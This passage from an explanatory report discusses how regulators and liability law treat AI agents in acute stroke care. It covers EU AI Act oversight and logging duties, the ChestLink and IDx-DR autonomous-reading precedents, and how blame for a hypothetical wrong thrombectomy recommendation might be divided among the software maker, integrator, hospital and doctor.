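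These rules rely on a clear intended purpose, which is harder to define for agents. The British regulator, the MHRA, discusses this difficulty in its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, which contrasts AI systems with traditional devices that have a fixed design and a fairly narrow purpose. An agent told to "evaluate for acute stroke" could use its tools in ways that no manufacturer had listed.

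The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, a category that includes AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. Two of them matter most for unreviewed steps:

- **Human oversight:** People must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every step.
- **Logging:** The system must record events automatically, and the hospital must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. For an agent, a useful log would contain the whole trajectory, including warnings that never reached the report.

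These duties don't apply to stroke software yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, took effect on July 27 and postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation applies without these added duties.

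### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Regulators have allowed software to do a few narrow tasks without a doctor's review. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports a chest X-ray on its own if it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. All other X-rays go to a radiologist.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested ChestLink on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The software recognized 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99.1 percent, but it did so by clearing very few images, including only 120 of the 429 normal ones. It would have reported 130 X-rays (8.5 percent) without a radiologist, and 10 of those reports would have been wrong, including one for a patient with a critical finding. Radiologists had identified just 72 percent of the abnormal images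 in their original reports, so autonomous reporting might still be an improvement for the few X-rays it covers.

Oxipit first runs its software on a hospital's past X-rays. Radiologists then check the software's reports for a period before it works alone. A stroke service could copy this approach and the rule that every doubtful case goes to a person.

Much of the evidence on ChestLink doesn't apply to a stroke agent. ChestLink reads one kind of image and can give only one kind of report, so it can be tested by comparing that report with the truth, whereas a stroke agent can reach the same recommendation through many different sequences of tool calls. ChestLink also automates the negative result. In stroke, this would mean letting software decide alone that there is no clot or that a patient doesn't qualify for treatment, and unreviewed errors do the most harm in those decisions.

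The US also has a precedent in IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in 2018 to check photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist's interpretation. In a trial with 900 patients, it was right for about 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and 90 percent of those without it. Its result determines only whether the patient sees an eye specialist or repeats the test in a year, when a missed case can still be caught. Acute stroke has to be treated too quickly for a later test to correct a mistake.

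### Who answers for a wrong recommendation

Authorization doesn't settle who pays when a patient is harmed. Suppose the agent reports the false core of 85 mL for the invented patient, applies the 2019 guideline and advises against thrombectomy. A doctor signs the report, and she is left severely disabled. Her lawyers could make a case against at least four parties:

| Party | Case against it | Likely defense |
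|---|---|---|
| Perfusion software maker | The program returned 85 mL for a core of 20 mL | It warned of a poor arterial curve and expected a physician to look |
| Integrator | The connecting software dropped the warning | The hospital tested and accepted the agent |
| Hospital | It left the old guideline in the document collection | It relied on the integrator to keep the agent current |
| Doctor | The doctor signed without opening the curves or checking the rule | The report gave no sign of a problem |

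One view puts most of the legal risk on the doctor. Price, Gerke and Cohen argue in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that US law generally protects doctors who follow the standard of care, whatever the software advises. Doctors are therefore safest using AI to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. The invented patient met the 2026 criteria for thrombectomy, so a doctor who accepted the agent's refusal would be in a weak legal position. This rule gives doctors a strong reason to check the agent, but it also holds them responsible for evidence the system may never have shown them.

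Hospitals choose the software, maintain it and decide who reviews its results. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, advise hospitals to bargain over contract terms that shift liability from the developer to the buyer. A large hospital system may be able to do this. A small hospital with no stroke specialist at night has the most to gain from an agent but probably has less bargaining power.

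The American Medical Association, which has an interest in the question because it represents physicians, places responsibility on developers rather than doctors. Its policy is that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and should accept that liability and carry insurance. This is persuasive for a product like ChestLink, where one company controls the whole result, but harder to apply to the stroke agent, because the perfusion company had no control over how the integrator would use its number. Tracing an error to the language model is also difficult. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers often know little about how an outside model was built or trained.

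The EU's new Product Liability Directive strengthens the case against the integrator. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as its manufacturer. Courts may also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

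The integrator seems the fairest party to hold responsible first for errors that arise between tools, because it alone decides which warnings pass from one step to the next. The hospital should be responsible for its own settings and staffing, and the tool maker for faults within the tool's intended use. In the invented patient's case, dividing responsibility this way would require a stored copy of the original output from RAPID, the perfusion program. If only the final report survived, the lawyers couldn't establish whether RAPID had failed to give a warning or the integrator's software had deleted it.
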